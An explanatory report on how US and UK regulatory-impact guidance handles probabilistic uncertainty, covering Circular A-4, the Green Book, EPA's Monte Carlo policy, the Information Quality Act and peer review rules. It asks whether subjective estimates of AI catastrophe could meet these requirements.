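# Probabilistic uncertainty requirements in US and UK regulatory-analysis guidance, and whether they fit estimates of AI catastrophe

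## Regulatory analysis in the US and UK and the meaning of probability in it

In regulatory analysis, officials estimate the costs and benefits of a proposed rule before the government issues it. US agencies report their findings in a regulatory impact analysis (RIA), and British departments report theirs in an impact assessment. The US manual for this work is Circular A-4, published by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the president's office that oversees agencies' budgets and rules. The British manual is the Green Book, published by HM Treasury, the finance ministry.

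Many of the benefits in these documents are uncertain. A rule on dam inspections produces a benefit only if a dam would otherwise have failed, which nobody knows beforehand. Officials must quantify this uncertainty where they can, and Circular A-4 requires a formal quantitative analysis of it for the largest US rules, those with effects above $1 billion a year.

Artificial intelligence is a hard case for this kind of analysis. Since 2022, researchers and forecasters have published probabilities that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, such as the death of a large part of humanity. These estimates are based only on their judgment, because no such catastrophe has happened. Whether an official could use such an estimate in an impact analysis depends partly on procedure and partly on what probability is taken to mean.

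### Who writes and reviews the analysis in the US

The current US procedure dates from September 1993, when President Clinton (1993) issued *Executive Order 12866*. The order directed federal agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of planned rules, compare alternatives (including not regulating), and choose the approach with the largest net benefits unless a statute requires another.

The agency proposing a rule writes the analysis. It first sends a list of its planned rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), an office within OMB, and marks those it considers "significant". OIRA can designate others as significant. For each significant rule, the agency must submit the draft text, an explanation of why the rule is needed and an assessment of its costs and benefits. If the rule may have an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, or materially harm a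 sector, jobs, the environment or public health and safety, the agency must also quantify the benefits and costs as far as feasible and explain why it prefers its plan to the alternatives. OIRA then has 90 days to clear the draft or send it back, with one possible extension of 30 days and more time if the agency head requests it.

The order covers only what agencies issue, so it does not apply to acts of Congress. It also exempts rules on military or foreign affairs functions, apart from procurement and trade in non-defence goods. Clinton left out the independent regulatory agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but President Trump brought them in with Executive Order 14215 in 2025. *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (Clark, 2025), written for these agencies by OIRA's acting head, explains that an RIA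 should show whether a rule's benefits are likely to justify its costs and which alternative would do best. An RIA also makes the agency answerable to the public and leaves a strong record of the reasons for its choice, which matters if someone later sues.

People still argue about which rules the duty should cover. *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck, November 2026) reports the argument of Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center that tax and benefit rules should be exempt because cost-benefit analysis offers little useful guidance on many of them.

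The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs' *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a primer for agencies, divides the work into nine steps. For a rule that would make dam owners pay for yearly inspections, the agency first explains why owners would not inspect enough on their own. It describes the baseline, meaning its best assessment of the world without the rule, and picks a time horizon no longer than it can reasonably forecast. It identifies alternatives, at least one stricter and one laxer than the option it prefers, and works out the consequences of each. It values these in dollars where it can, discounts future sums at 3 and 7 percent a year, and describes whatever it could not value. It characterises the uncertainty in the results only at the ninth step. For a rare disaster, though, the agency can hardly leave uncertainty until then, because the baseline is the probability that the dam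 fails if the government does nothing.

### Who writes and reviews it in the UK

In Britain, as in the US, the department that proposes a measure writes the assessment. OMB both issues the American manual and checks agencies' work against it, but the British government splits these two jobs. HM Treasury sets out the method in *The Green Book (2026)*, which departments must follow for significant public spending and should also use to appraise regulations. The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), an independent advisory body, checks the assessments under separate rules, the UK government's *Better Regulation Framework guidance* of 2023.

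The department starts with an options assessment, an early, less developed study that compares different solutions to the problem. The department's Better Regulation Unit sends it to the RPC. Later the department must produce a final impact assessment for Parliament, unless the measure's impact is under £10 million in either direction, according to the UK government's *Sending an options assessment to the Regulatory Policy Committee for scrutiny*.

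The UK's Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC) comments on the quality of a department's evidence and its assessment of the likely effects, but does not judge the merits of the policy. In the US, OIRA's reviewers also check drafts against the president's priorities, as Clark told the agencies. *RPC Case Histories* (2025) warns departments that thin treatment of the options is reason enough for a "not fit for purpose" rating.

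A US agency should normally choose the option with the highest net benefits, whereas a British department treats the ratio of benefits to costs as one element in a "balanced judgement" of value for money. The other elements are risk, the burden on public funds, the distribution of gains and losses, and any effects that the department cannot express in money. Both governments tell officials to match the effort they put into an analysis to the stakes, so the analysis of a modest rule may properly include only a few lines on uncertainty.

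### Expected value

Suppose that a dam has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, and that a failure would cost $10 billion. The expected value of the loss is the average of all the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

0.01 × $10 billion + 0.99 × $0 = $100 million a year

Averaged over many similar dams and years, the loss per dam would be close to $100 million a year, so analysts treat that figure as the yearly cost of the risk, even though no single year would bring a loss of that size. If inspections halve the chance of failure, their expected benefit is $50 million a year. If they cost $30 million, their net benefit to society is $20 million.

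If the chance of failure is instead 0.1 percent and everything else stays the same, the inspections still halve it, but the benefit falls to $5 million and the rule's net cost is $25 million a year. The rule breaks even at a 0.6 percent chance of failure. Engineers could therefore agree on every detail of the dam, the flood and the inspections and still reach opposite conclusions about the rule because they disagreed about the chance of failure.

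Part of the $10 billion would represent deaths. Agencies put a monetary value on them using the value of a statistical life, which is the total a group of people would pay for small reductions in each member's risk of dying that together prevent one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $90 to remove a one-in-100,000 risk of dying, for example, the value of a statistical life is $9 million.

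OIRA's primer gives agencies two ways to handle uncertainty. If an agency can assign a probability to each scenario, it should calculate expected values and show the whole distribution of results. If it cannot, it may build a central scenario from its best estimates, add plausible high and low scenarios, and use the central figures in place of expected values. This shortcut does little harm when outcomes cluster around the middle, but it is badly wrong for the dam. By far the most likely scenario is that the dam holds, so the central estimates of the loss and of the benefit of inspecting are both zero. The high and low scenarios may not help either. OIRA wants them to span something like a confidence interval, not every possible outcome, and an interval that covers 95 or even 99 years out of 100 can leave out the failure. An agency that wants its analysis to count a rare disaster therefore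 needs a probability for it.

### Kinds of uncertainty and kinds of probability

The height of a river's yearly flood differs from one year to the next. Risk analysts call this variability. A longer record will describe the spread of floods more exactly but will not narrow it. An engineer who is unsure whether a dam's foundations have a hidden crack, by contrast, lacks knowledge that a survey could supply. An analysis may have to include both kinds of uncertainty, and it helps to separate them because spending on research can reduce ignorance but not variability. To combine many uncertain inputs, analysts often use Monte Carlo analysis, in which a computer draws values at random thousands of times to build up the distribution of a result. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began investigating such methods in the 1990s, according to Resources for the Future's *Not a Sure Thing*.

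Probabilities also differ in where they come from. If a river has topped a certain height in five of the past hundred years, 5 percent is a frequency, and anyone with the same records will get the same number. An engineer who puts the chance of a cracked foundation at 5 percent is giving a subjective probability, which is how likely a person judges something to be, given what they know. A colleague who has seen other drawings may say 20 percent, and neither need be mistaken. Such judgments can be tested to some extent, because over a long run of statements given a 5 percent probability, about one in twenty should turn out true. For an event that can happen only once and has not happened yet, the test can use only the forecaster's record on other questions.

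The formula for expected value is the same for subjective and measured probabilities. A 1 percent probability multiplied by $10 billion gives $100 million in either case. Any reason for treating the two differently must come from outside the formula, such as from a rule about what evidence an agency may rely on.

Researchers call it deep uncertainty when experts cannot agree on how to model a problem or on the probabilities that any model should yield. For example, one group of engineers might think the dam would fail by slow seepage and put the yearly chance at 1 percent, while another group rejects the seepage model and puts it at 0.1 percent. An analyst who weights the groups equally gets an average of 0.55 percent, and the inspection rule narrowly fails. If the analyst gives the seepage group 60 percent of the weight, the average rises to 0.64 percent and the rule passes. The analyst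 cannot determine from flood records which weights to use.

*Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022), a post about climate tipping points on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, calls such cases a major blind spot of cost-benefit analysis. The method's techniques work when analysts can quantify the probability of harm with reasonable confidence. The post acknowledges that decision science has no agreed solution for uncertain catastrophes, but it also criticizes OMB's 2003 guidance as vague and behind developments in the field.

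An estimate of AI catastrophe is the harder case under each of these distinctions. It concerns something people do not know, it is subjective, and the experts who make these estimates disagree about both how the harm would happen and how likely it is.

### What happens when officials ignore the guidance

Circular A-4 and the Green Book are instructions from one part of the executive to another. In the US, Circular A-4 has some force because an agency generally may not publish a significant rule until OIRA finishes its review or the time allowed for review runs out. If the analysis is inadequate, OIRA can return the draft rule with a letter explaining why. Clark describes these public letters as typically a last resort, used when talks inside the government have failed. An agency head who still disagrees can take the matter to the president, who decides it or asks the vice president to decide.

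Outsiders have much less power over agencies. Clinton's order creates no right enforceable in court, so a company or campaign group cannot sue an agency merely for leaving out a probability distribution that OMB wanted. They can still challenge the rule on ordinary legal grounds, such as that it is arbitrary, and a weak analysis may then count against the agency. OMB's memoranda to agencies have a similar legal status. The National Law Review observed that one from October 2025, on speeding up deregulation, lacks the force of law but will probably have substantial influence.

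The executive can lift the requirements it imposes. OIRA may waive its review of a significant rule, which also removes the duty to submit an assessment. A president can replace the manual itself, as Trump did with Executive Order 14192 (Federal Register 2025), which ordered OMB to bring back the 2003 text of Circular A-4. The order also requires agencies to identify at least ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and to keep the total added cost of the year's rules well below zero. That cap counts only costs, so a rule that averts an expected loss many times its own cost counts against it as much as an equally expensive rule with no benefit. The Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* finds that Executive Order 12866 remains in effect but that newer policies have substantially changed how it works.

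In Britain, the main sanction for a poor assessment is embarrassment. The RPC may ask for changes or give the assessment a red rating, but it only advises, and ministers can proceed anyway. Departments are also legally required to review many existing regulations after a set period, but they don't always do so. In *Departments are still failing to meet their legal obligations to review regulations*, Gibson (2026), who chairs the RPC, counted 40 overdue reviews in November 2026, down from 47 in May. The same month, ministers restored the Better Regulation Executive, a central unit tasked with cutting the administrative burden of regulation by 25 percent before the end of the Parliament (Business Quarter, *Government revives business regulation reform executive*, 2026).

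### The main documents by date

- **1993:** Executive Order 12866, the basis of OIRA's review.
- **1994 to 2017:** reports by the US National Academies on how agencies should treat uncertainty in decisions about risk.
- **1997:** EPA's *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis*.
- **2000:** the Information Quality Act, on the standard of information that agencies release. OMB's guidelines under it followed in 2002, and its bulletin on peer review in 2005.
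- **2003:** a new edition of the Green Book in the UK and, on September 17, the first Circular A-4 in the US. The circular took effect for proposed rules in January 2004 and for final rules a year later, according to Graham, in *OMB's Circular No. A-4, New Guidelines for the Conduct of Regulatory Analysis*.
- **November 2023:** a revised Circular A-4, which applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025, by the account in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.
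- **February 2025:** OMB's withdrawal of the 2023 revision and return to the 2003 text.
- **February 2026:** the current edition of the Green Book.

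## EPA's adoption of Monte Carlo analysis, 1983 to 2014

In 1983 the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, divided health risk assessment into four steps: determining whether a substance can cause harm, how the harm grows with the dose, how much of the substance people take in, and what risk results. The council also asked for a clear discussion of the uncertainties. EPA's *Risk Assessment Guidance for Superfund* (2001), a manual for the federal programme that cleans up hazardous waste sites, follows the same four steps. For most of the years between 1983 and 2001, however, EPA expressed a risk as a single number.

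### Protective defaults

At a site with polluted groundwater, the agency calculates the lifetime risk of cancer from drinking the water roughly as follows:

risk = toxicity × (concentration × litres a day × days a year × years) ÷ (body weight × days in a lifetime)

Nobody knows these quantities for every resident, so the assessor fills the gaps with default values: 2 litres a day, 350 days a year, 30 years, a body weight of 70 kilograms and a lifetime of 70 years. Suppose that the water contains 0.01 milligrams per litre of a chemical whose toxicity, in the units EPA uses for cancer, is 0.1. The risk is then:

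0.1 × (0.01 × 2 × 350 × 30) ÷ (70 × 25,550) = 0.000012

or about 12 in a million.

The default values for water intake, days of exposure and years of exposure are high, while the one for body weight is an average. By EPA's figures, only about a tenth of Americans drink more than the default 2 litres of tap water a day. EPA intends the result to represent the highest exposure reasonably expected at the site, but the calculation does not show what share of residents face a larger risk, which could be one in ten or one in a thousand.

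Defaults are familiar, take few resources to apply, and make assessments of different sites consistent. An agency that protects health also has good reason to err on the side of caution. The Center for Progressive Reform's *New EPA White Paper on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a comment by an advocacy group, calls defaults the most straightforward way to deal with uncertainty. However, EPA's *Risk Assessment Forum White Paper* (2014) concedes that nobody can say how cautious the final number is, which makes it hard to compare one risk with another.

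### Why cautious inputs compound

People who drink unusually large amounts of water do not necessarily live at the same address for an unusually long time. An estimate that multiplies high values for both therefore applies to few people, and each additional cautious input makes it apply to even fewer.

Suppose that a risk is the product of three independent quantities, each with a lognormal distribution. This means that the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, so most values lie fairly close together and a few are very large. Let each have a median of 1 and a geometric standard deviation of 2, so that about two-thirds of people fall between half the median and twice the median. (The figure for tap water in the US is about 1.8.) The 95th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.645 standard deviations above its middle, so the 95th percentile of each input is 2^1.645, or 3.13. An assessor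 who multiplies the three together gets:

3.13 × 3.13 × 3.13 ≈ 31 times the median

The true 95th percentile of the product is much lower. When independent quantities multiply, the variances of their logarithms add up, so the spread of the product on the logarithmic scale is √3 times that of a single input, not three times:

2^(1.645 × √3) ≈ 7 times the median

The assessor meant to estimate exposure at the 95th percentile but has instead estimated it at about the 99.8th. With five such inputs, multiplying the cautious values gives about 300 times the median exposure, while the true 95th percentile is only 13 times the median.

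The error is larger still in a cost-benefit analysis, because expected value depends on the mean. The mean of each input is 1.27 times its median, and the mean of the product is 1.27³, or about 2. Benefits calculated from the cautious figure of 31 would therefore be about 15 times too large. A cautious estimate that is suitable for deciding whether a well is safe to drink from can badly distort an analysis of whether a rule is worth its cost.

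Real assessments mix high and average values, so they usually overshoot by less than this. But critics had long accused the agency of exaggerating risks, and it could not easily answer them because it did not know how much its estimates overstated them. In 1994 the National Academies also criticized the agency's defaults.

### How a Monte Carlo analysis works

Monte Carlo analysis replaces the single values with distributions. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam used it at Los Alamos in 1946, and by the 1990s a desktop computer could run in minutes an analysis that had recently taken days. Some of EPA's regional offices accepted the method before its headquarters did. The Region 3 office in Philadelphia allowed it as an option in *Use of Monte Carlo Simulation in Risk Assessments*, because single numbers gave managers so little information about uncertainty.

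The assessor begins by choosing a distribution for each input that matters. EPA's *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997) recommends first considering the process that produces the quantity. A quantity that results from multiplying many factors tends to be lognormal. Physical limits can also rule out a distribution. The fraction of a chemical that the body absorbs cannot exceed 1, so a lognormal distribution, which has no upper limit, would be wrong for it. The assessor then fits the distribution to data. Statistical tests are better at rejecting a bad fit than at finding the best one, so EPA wants assessors to look at graphs as well. If the only data come from another region or from volunteers, the assessor must justify using them and discuss the likely bias.

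Inputs to a Monte Carlo analysis can be correlated. Heavier people, for example, have more skin, so a simulation that drew weight and skin area independently would produce some impossible combinations. Correlation also changes the result. If the logarithms of the three inputs in the example above had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the true 95th percentile would rise from 7 times the median to about 16 times. If they were perfectly correlated, it would be 31 times the median, the same result the assessor got by multiplying the cautious values. Where data on correlation are missing, EPA recommends trying a range of assumptions and reporting how much the result changes.

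The computer then draws one value from each distribution and uses them in the risk equation. The first draw might describe someone who weighs 65 kilograms and drinks 2 litres a day, the second someone who weighs 72 kilograms and drinks 1 litre. After 10,000 draws the assessor has 10,000 risks, which can represent a population of imaginary residents. Their average is the mean risk, and the 9,500th in ascending order is the 95th percentile.

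These results vary slightly each time the simulation is rerun with new random numbers, and they vary most in the tail. EPA notes that 5,000 draws may be enough to estimate the median to within 1 percent, but not the 95th percentile. More draws solve this problem, but they don't improve an input distribution whose own tail is based on only a few measurements, and the tail is usually where assessors have the least data.

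Finally, the assessor tests sensitivity by changing the inputs and seeing which of them move the result. Those are the ones worth measuring better.

A single run of this kind shows how risk varies among people. It can also include the assessor's uncertainty, but mixing the two in one distribution makes the result hard to interpret. More advanced analyses therefore use two loops. The outer loop draws a value for something the assessor does not know, such as the true average concentration in the water, and the inner loop draws thousands of residents as if that value were correct. In EPA's example of a possible result, the best estimate is that 10 percent of the people exposed face a risk above one in a million, and the assessor is 95 percent sure that no more than 20 percent do.

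### The conditions of 1997

Outside experts proposed standards for Monte Carlo analysis before EPA did. *Principles of Good Practice for the Use of Monte Carlo Techniques* (Burmaster and Anderson, 1994) proposed fourteen principles, partly so that readers could tell an assessor's assumptions from the data. EPA held a workshop in May 1996 and published sixteen principles of its own in 1997.

In May 1997, EPA's *Policy for Use of Probabilistic Analysis in Risk Assessment* formally accepted Monte Carlo analysis and similar techniques as viable tools, "given adequate supporting data and credible assumptions". Agency staff could no longer reject an assessment merely because it used these techniques, but the policy did not require anyone to use them.

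An assessment had to meet eight conditions. The assessor must:

1. define the questions and discuss any especially exposed or vulnerable groups, such as children;
2. document the data, models, software and main assumptions well enough for someone else to reproduce the result;
3. present a sensitivity analysis and apply the method to the factors that matter;
4. discuss and account for moderate or strong correlations;
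5. show and justify every distribution, and separate variability from uncertainty where possible;
6. discuss how stable the middle and the tail of the result are;
7. report the old-style single estimate as well, if possible;
8. make sure that the exposure figures match the assumptions already built into the toxicity figures.

Most of these conditions concern openness more than accuracy. An assessor could meet them with a poor distribution, but a reviewer could find it, replace it and rerun the analysis.

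For human health, the policy covered exposure to a chemical but not the relationship between dose and harm, which EPA thought needed more study first. The toxicity figure therefore remained a single number, and if that number was ten times too high, so was every percentile of the estimated risk. For wildlife, the policy covered both exposure and the relationship between dose and harm.

The agency was also wary of distributions that came from experts instead of measurements. It warned that they could be considerably biased and that readers might mistake them for hard data. EPA allowed them if the assessor was explicit about using them, and thought they could help identify which variables needed more data. If they appreciably affected the result, the assessor had to highlight this.

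### Three tiers at Superfund sites

A Monte Carlo analysis costs more than a single estimate, takes longer to review and is harder to explain to people living near a site. EPA therefore told Superfund staff in 2001 to work in tiers and to stop as soon as they knew enough to decide.

Every site gets a first-tier assessment, which uses single values. The manager compares the result with the programme's usual range of concern, from one in a million to one in 10,000. If the manager has confidence in the estimate, a risk clearly below the range can justify leaving the site alone, and one clearly above it can justify a clean-up. The risk of 12 in a million calculated earlier falls inside the range. If the manager has little confidence in that estimate, they may collect more data or move to the second tier.

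The second tier is normally a Monte Carlo analysis of how risk varies among people. It shows where the single estimate falls in the distribution. If 12 in a million were the 99th percentile, and somewhat lower percentiles fell below the range of concern, the case for leaving the site alone would be stronger. EPA tells managers to base the decision on a person at the high end of risk, between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles, and suggests starting at the 95th. It urges caution about the 99.9th because results at that extreme are often unstable.

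The third tier adds the two-loop analysis and other advanced methods when uncertainty about several inputs at once could affect the decision. If the data are so limited that a Monte Carlo result remains very uncertain, the manager may give more weight to the simple estimate.

At each stage the manager asks whether further analysis could change what the agency does. The same test would apply to the rule on dam inspections, which broke even at a 0.6 percent yearly chance of failure. If all plausible estimates lay between 2 and 5 percent, refining them would be pointless because they would all be above the break-even point. More work might be worth paying for if the estimates ran from 0.1 to 1 percent, since some would then fall on each side of it.

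### Pesticides, playsets and the Hudson River

The 2014 white paper describes sixteen of the agency's own assessments, eleven on human health and five on ecology. One concerns pesticide residues in food. Until 1998, the pesticide office assumed that farmers treated the entire crop, that every treated item carried the maximum legal residue, and that consumers ate an amount around the 95th percentile. The office could not say how many people, if any, were exposed to that much residue. Manufacturers could argue that the office had picked that level arbitrarily.

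Its replacement, the Dietary Exposure Evaluation Model, uses a government survey of what individuals eat each day and residue measurements from field trials, monitoring programmes and shops. It estimates exposure for the general population and 26 subgroups, including infants. According to EPA, the new model's estimate of exposure at the 99.9th percentile was significantly lower than the old single estimate in most of the cases the office had reviewed. The old method had therefore usually overstated exposure, even for the most exposed person in a thousand.

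Part of that fall came not from the random draws but from the more refined assessments' use of data on how much of the crop farmers actually treat, instead of assuming that they treat all of it. EPA had warned in 1997 that a large gap between a single estimate and a Monte Carlo result usually means that the data or methods have changed too.

Better data can also raise an estimate. On the Hudson River, where industrial chemicals called PCBs had contaminated the fish, assessors would normally have assumed that people ate the fish for as long as they lived in the area, but an angler can move house and keep fishing in the same place. The regional office combined a statewide survey of anglers with census data on migration from the five surrounding counties. It found that both the median and the 95th percentile of the time people spent fishing there were higher than the supposedly protective defaults,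 which would therefore have understated how long people were exposed.

In a third assessment, EPA scientists studied children's exposure to arsenic from playsets and decks made of treated wood. They set every input to its median, then moved each in turn to its 25th or 75th percentile and recorded how far the estimated exposure shifted. Using these results and a statistical regression, they identified six critical inputs, including how much residue passes from wood to skin, how often children wash their hands and how often they put their hands in their mouths. EPA concluded that it most needed better data on the residue on the wood and its transfer to the hand. It then used the six inputs to help shape a full two-loop analysis.

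In all three cases the agency had data from food diaries, residue tests, surveys of anglers or observations of children, so a critic who disliked a distribution could ask to see the data behind it or collect more. The random draws combined this data without the exaggeration that comes from multiplying worst cases, but they added no new information. No comparable data exist for an event that has never happened, such as an AI catastrophe, and 10,000 draws from one person's guess would only reproduce the guess. The agency did later use Monte Carlo methods with experts' judgments, most prominently on deaths from fine particles in the air, but those experts had studies of real populations to interpret.

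### Status in 2026

EPA lists the 1997 policy and the accompanying principles on its website, but neither is binding. Under the policy, the agency chooses the method in each case unless a law provides otherwise, and departures from the policy are no reason to delay a decision. The principles are a minimum set, which assessors may improve on if they can defend the improvement scientifically. The Superfund manual of 2001 also creates no legal duties and allows officials to take a different approach at a particular site. The 2014 white paper describes methods without prescribing any. A company could therefore cite all four documents when requesting a Monte Carlo analysis of its site, but none of them would require the agency to do one.

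## The Information Quality Act and OMB's peer review standards, 2000 to 2025

EPA's policy on Monte Carlo analysis covered only one agency. In December 2000 Congress passed the Information Quality Act, a single section of a long spending law, which addresses the quality of information published across the federal government. Graham (2002), in *Agency Draft Information Quality Guidelines*, names Jo Ann Emerson, a Republican representative from Missouri, as its principal sponsor. According to *Background on Data Quality Guidelines*, by the advocacy group Center for Effective Government, Emerson added the section at the last moment and Congress held no hearings or floor debate on it. There is therefore little evidence of what Congress meant beyond the text itself.

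That text required OMB to issue guidelines by September 30, 2001 on the "quality, objectivity, utility, and integrity" of the information that agencies disseminate. Each agency then had a year to issue its own guidelines and set up a procedure for affected people to seek corrections. Agencies also had to report to OMB on the complaints they received. The Act did not define the four terms, so OMB had to decide what they meant.

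### OMB's guidelines of 2002

OMB's *Guidelines for Ensuring and Maximizing the Quality, Objectivity, Utility, and Integrity* (2002) define quality as a combination of utility, integrity, and objectivity. Utility is usefulness to the intended users, including the public. Integrity is security against tampering. Objectivity means that the information is accurate and unbiased, it comes from sound research methods, and the agency presents it clearly and completely. If independent outside experts have formally reviewed a result, the agency may presume that it is objective, but a critic can rebut the presumption.

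The guidelines apply only to information that an agency presents as its own view. They do not cover a statement that the agency clearly labels as someone's opinion, or a paper that a government scientist publishes with a suitable disclaimer. But once an agency relies on an outsider's work to support a rule, the guidelines apply to that work. OMB gives the example of five peer-reviewed studies that nobody expects to affect policy when they are published. Before basing a far-reaching rule on them two years later, an agency must check them against the stricter standard for "influential" information.

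Information is influential if the agency can reasonably determine that it will have a "clear and substantial impact" on important public policies or private-sector decisions. Its results must be "capable of being substantially reproduced", which means an independent analyst applying identical methods to the same data would get similar results, within an acceptable degree of imprecision. OMB accepts less imprecision for more important information.

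OMB wanted agencies to disclose enough for outsiders to change an assumption and see how much it affected the result, though nobody has to repeat the analysis. Some commenters wanted OMB to require that other work confirm an influential result, but OMB thought this too stringent, partly because a regulatory impact analysis is often the only formal analysis of its subject.

OMB was more lenient about the original data. Agencies may decide, after consulting scientists in the field, which kinds of data they can practicably test for reproducibility. Researchers cannot, for example, recreate the radiation exposures that followed the Chernobyl accident. If data or models must stay confidential, the agency has to run especially rigorous checks on its results and still disclose its sources, methods and assumptions.

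### The standard from the Safe Drinking Water Act

For risks to health, safety and the environment, OMB added a standard that Congress had written in 1996 for drinking water. Agencies must either adopt it or adapt it to their own work. It requires them to use the best available peer-reviewed science, and data collected by accepted methods or the best methods available. When an agency publishes a risk estimate in support of a rule, it must also specify, as far as practicable:

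- each population that the estimate covers;
- the expected risk or a central estimate for that population;
- each appropriate upper or lower bound;
- each significant uncertainty, and the studies that would help to resolve it;
- the peer-reviewed studies that support the estimate or fail to support it, and how the agency reconciled conflicts between them.

For the dam, an agency would identify the towns downstream, give a central estimate of the yearly chance of failure with bounds such as 0.1 and 1 percent, and note that a survey of the foundations could narrow the range. A single cautious figure, like those EPA's default values produce, would not be enough unless the agency could show that a central estimate was impracticable.

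The standard requires an estimate and bounds, but not a full probability distribution. In 2006 OMB proposed more detailed rules in a bulletin on risk assessment, but a National Academies committee rejected the bulletin. OMB's *Standards Policy*, a list of its documents in this field, includes only a September 2007 memorandum of updated principles for risk analysis.

### Peer review

OMB was reluctant to rely on journals' peer review because respected journals had published flawed and even falsified research. In December 2004, after 187 public comments on a first draft and 57 on a second, it set minimum peer review standards for the whole government. OMB's *Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review* (2005) requires agencies to have specialists review all influential scientific information before releasing it. For most of this information, the agency can choose the form of review,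 from a few letters to a public panel.

Stricter rules apply to "highly influential" scientific assessments. An assessment qualifies if it could have an impact of more than $500 million in any year, if it is novel, controversial or precedent-setting, or if it is of significant interest to several agencies. The impact can be either the costs or the benefits of a rule that uses the assessment. Either the agency or the head of OIRA can decide that an assessment qualifies, a power that the Congressional Research Service's *Peer Review* calls significant.

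An agency must choose reviewers primarily for their expertise. As a group, they should also represent the range of respected scientific views, but not the range of political or commercial interests. The agency must examine their investments, consulting work and other ties to the companies it regulates. For a highly influential assessment, it must exclude its own scientists, with one narrow exception, and should avoid using the same reviewers repeatedly. It publishes its instructions to the reviewers, their names and credentials, their report and its own reply, but need not reveal who made which comment.

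OMB defines a scientific assessment as an evaluation of a body of knowledge that may apply "best professional judgment to bridge uncertainties". Reviewers can help separate facts from judgments and comment on whether the judgments are reasonable. They are not to advise on how much uncertainty is acceptable or how much caution to build into the analysis, because those are policy choices for the government.

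The exemptions are broad. They include:

- some information on national security, foreign affairs and trade negotiations, where review would interfere with secrecy or speed;
- urgent health and safety findings;
- most decisions on individual permits and licences;
- routine statistics and financial information;
- RIAs, because OIRA and other agencies already review them.

The exemption for RIAs does not cover the data and formal models behind them. An agency therefore cannot avoid peer review of a dam-failure model by putting its results in an RIA. But it can use the main findings of a National Academies report without further review, and its head can waive the requirements for a compelling reason.

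### The 2019 update and requests for correction

By 2019 many agencies had copied OMB's definition of "influential" into their own guidelines. In *Improving Implementation of the Information Quality Act* (memorandum M-19-15), Vought (2019), then OMB's acting director, told them to be more specific. He wrote that information is influential when it is a principal basis for a decision, so that the agency would find it difficult to reach the same decision without it. In the dam example, the chance of failure would easily pass this test, because the inspection rule is worth its cost only if that chance exceeds 0.6 percent. It would not pass if a statute required the inspections regardless of the risk.

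Under the memorandum, agencies should also publish the computer code behind influential results where the law allows. An agency that uses outside data or models must publish enough about them for the public to reproduce the agency's conclusions. Agencies should describe the probabilities of their optimistic and pessimistic projections, including the best and worst cases.

OMB later softened the request for probabilities. In *Improving Implementation of the Information Quality Act* (2023), a set of answers to agencies' questions, OMB explained that the memorandum had accidentally omitted the words "where appropriate" when quoting an older White House text. OMB added that such probabilities were not always feasible or useful, and that agencies could use professional judgment to decide when to give them.

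Most of Vought's other changes concerned requests for correction, which agencies had often taken a year or more to answer. Agencies now had 120 days, unless the requester agreed to more. They had to reply to each argument about data quality, without debating the policy, and show OMB the draft reply before sending it. Officials who had worked on the first reply could not decide the appeal. E&E News reported that critics warned the changes could give industry more chances to delay rules and could make some public health data unusable.

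A successful request can correct a factual error or a misused statistical method without changing a rule, and the agency decides how much correction is appropriate. OMB told agencies that they could answer a repeated request by citing an earlier reply, and that they did not have to revise a literature review immediately after a single new study.

### Salt Institute v. Leavitt

In May 2003 the Salt Institute and the US Chamber of Commerce used the new procedure to challenge the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a government research body. The institute had publicized findings that all Americans could lower their blood pressure by eating less salt. The petitioners argued that this held only for some groups and that the findings should be qualified by factors such as age, race and history of high blood pressure. They asked for the raw data to check the findings. The institute treated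 the petition as an ordinary request for government records and denied it, then denied the appeal.

The petitioners sued, and the trial court dismissed the case because they lacked standing, meaning that they had not suffered the kind of injury needed to sue in federal court. It added that they had no right to judicial review in any case. On appeal, Luttig (2006) upheld the dismissal for a unanimous three-judge panel in *Salt Institute v. Leavitt*. He wrote that the Act "creates no legal rights in any third parties", because it only orders OMB to write guidelines and lists what they must contain. The petitioners had no legal right to the data or to accurate statements, so the agency could not have injured them by refusing their requests.

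The appeal court decided only the question of standing, and its ruling binds federal courts in five states, from Maryland to South Carolina. By then, though, another district court had also turned away a challenge under the Act. Under its own terms, the peer review bulletin creates no enforceable rights either. But an agency that relies on influential science for a rule must certify in the rule's official record that it has complied with the bulletin, so a company challenging the rule on ordinary legal grounds could still point to a false or missing certificate.

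### The 2025 order on "gold standard science"

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. It requires federal employees who use science in decisions to document the uncertainties, including how uncertainty in one part of a model carries through to the rest. They must also be open about how likely their assumptions and scenarios are. They may rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" scenarios only where the law requires it or the scenarios are "otherwise pertinent to the agency's action".

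The order cites two examples of the practice it is meant to stop, and in both, as it describes them, officials gave a worst case far more weight than its likelihood justified. The National Marine Fisheries Service had relied on a worst-case projection for the North Atlantic right whale that it thought "very likely" wrong, and an appeals court overturned its opinion. Agencies had also used a climate scenario called RCP 8.5, which assumes that the world burns more coal than estimates suggest it can recover.

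An expected value that weights a dam failure by its 1 percent probability arguably does not violate the order. But one could argue that if nearly all of a rule's benefit comes from one highly unlikely event, the agency is relying on that event however carefully it weights it. The order sets no threshold for "highly unlikely". Its exception for pertinent scenarios is wide enough to cover a rule meant to prevent a rare disaster, and the restriction can be read as applying only to scenarios that are both unlikely and too cautious.

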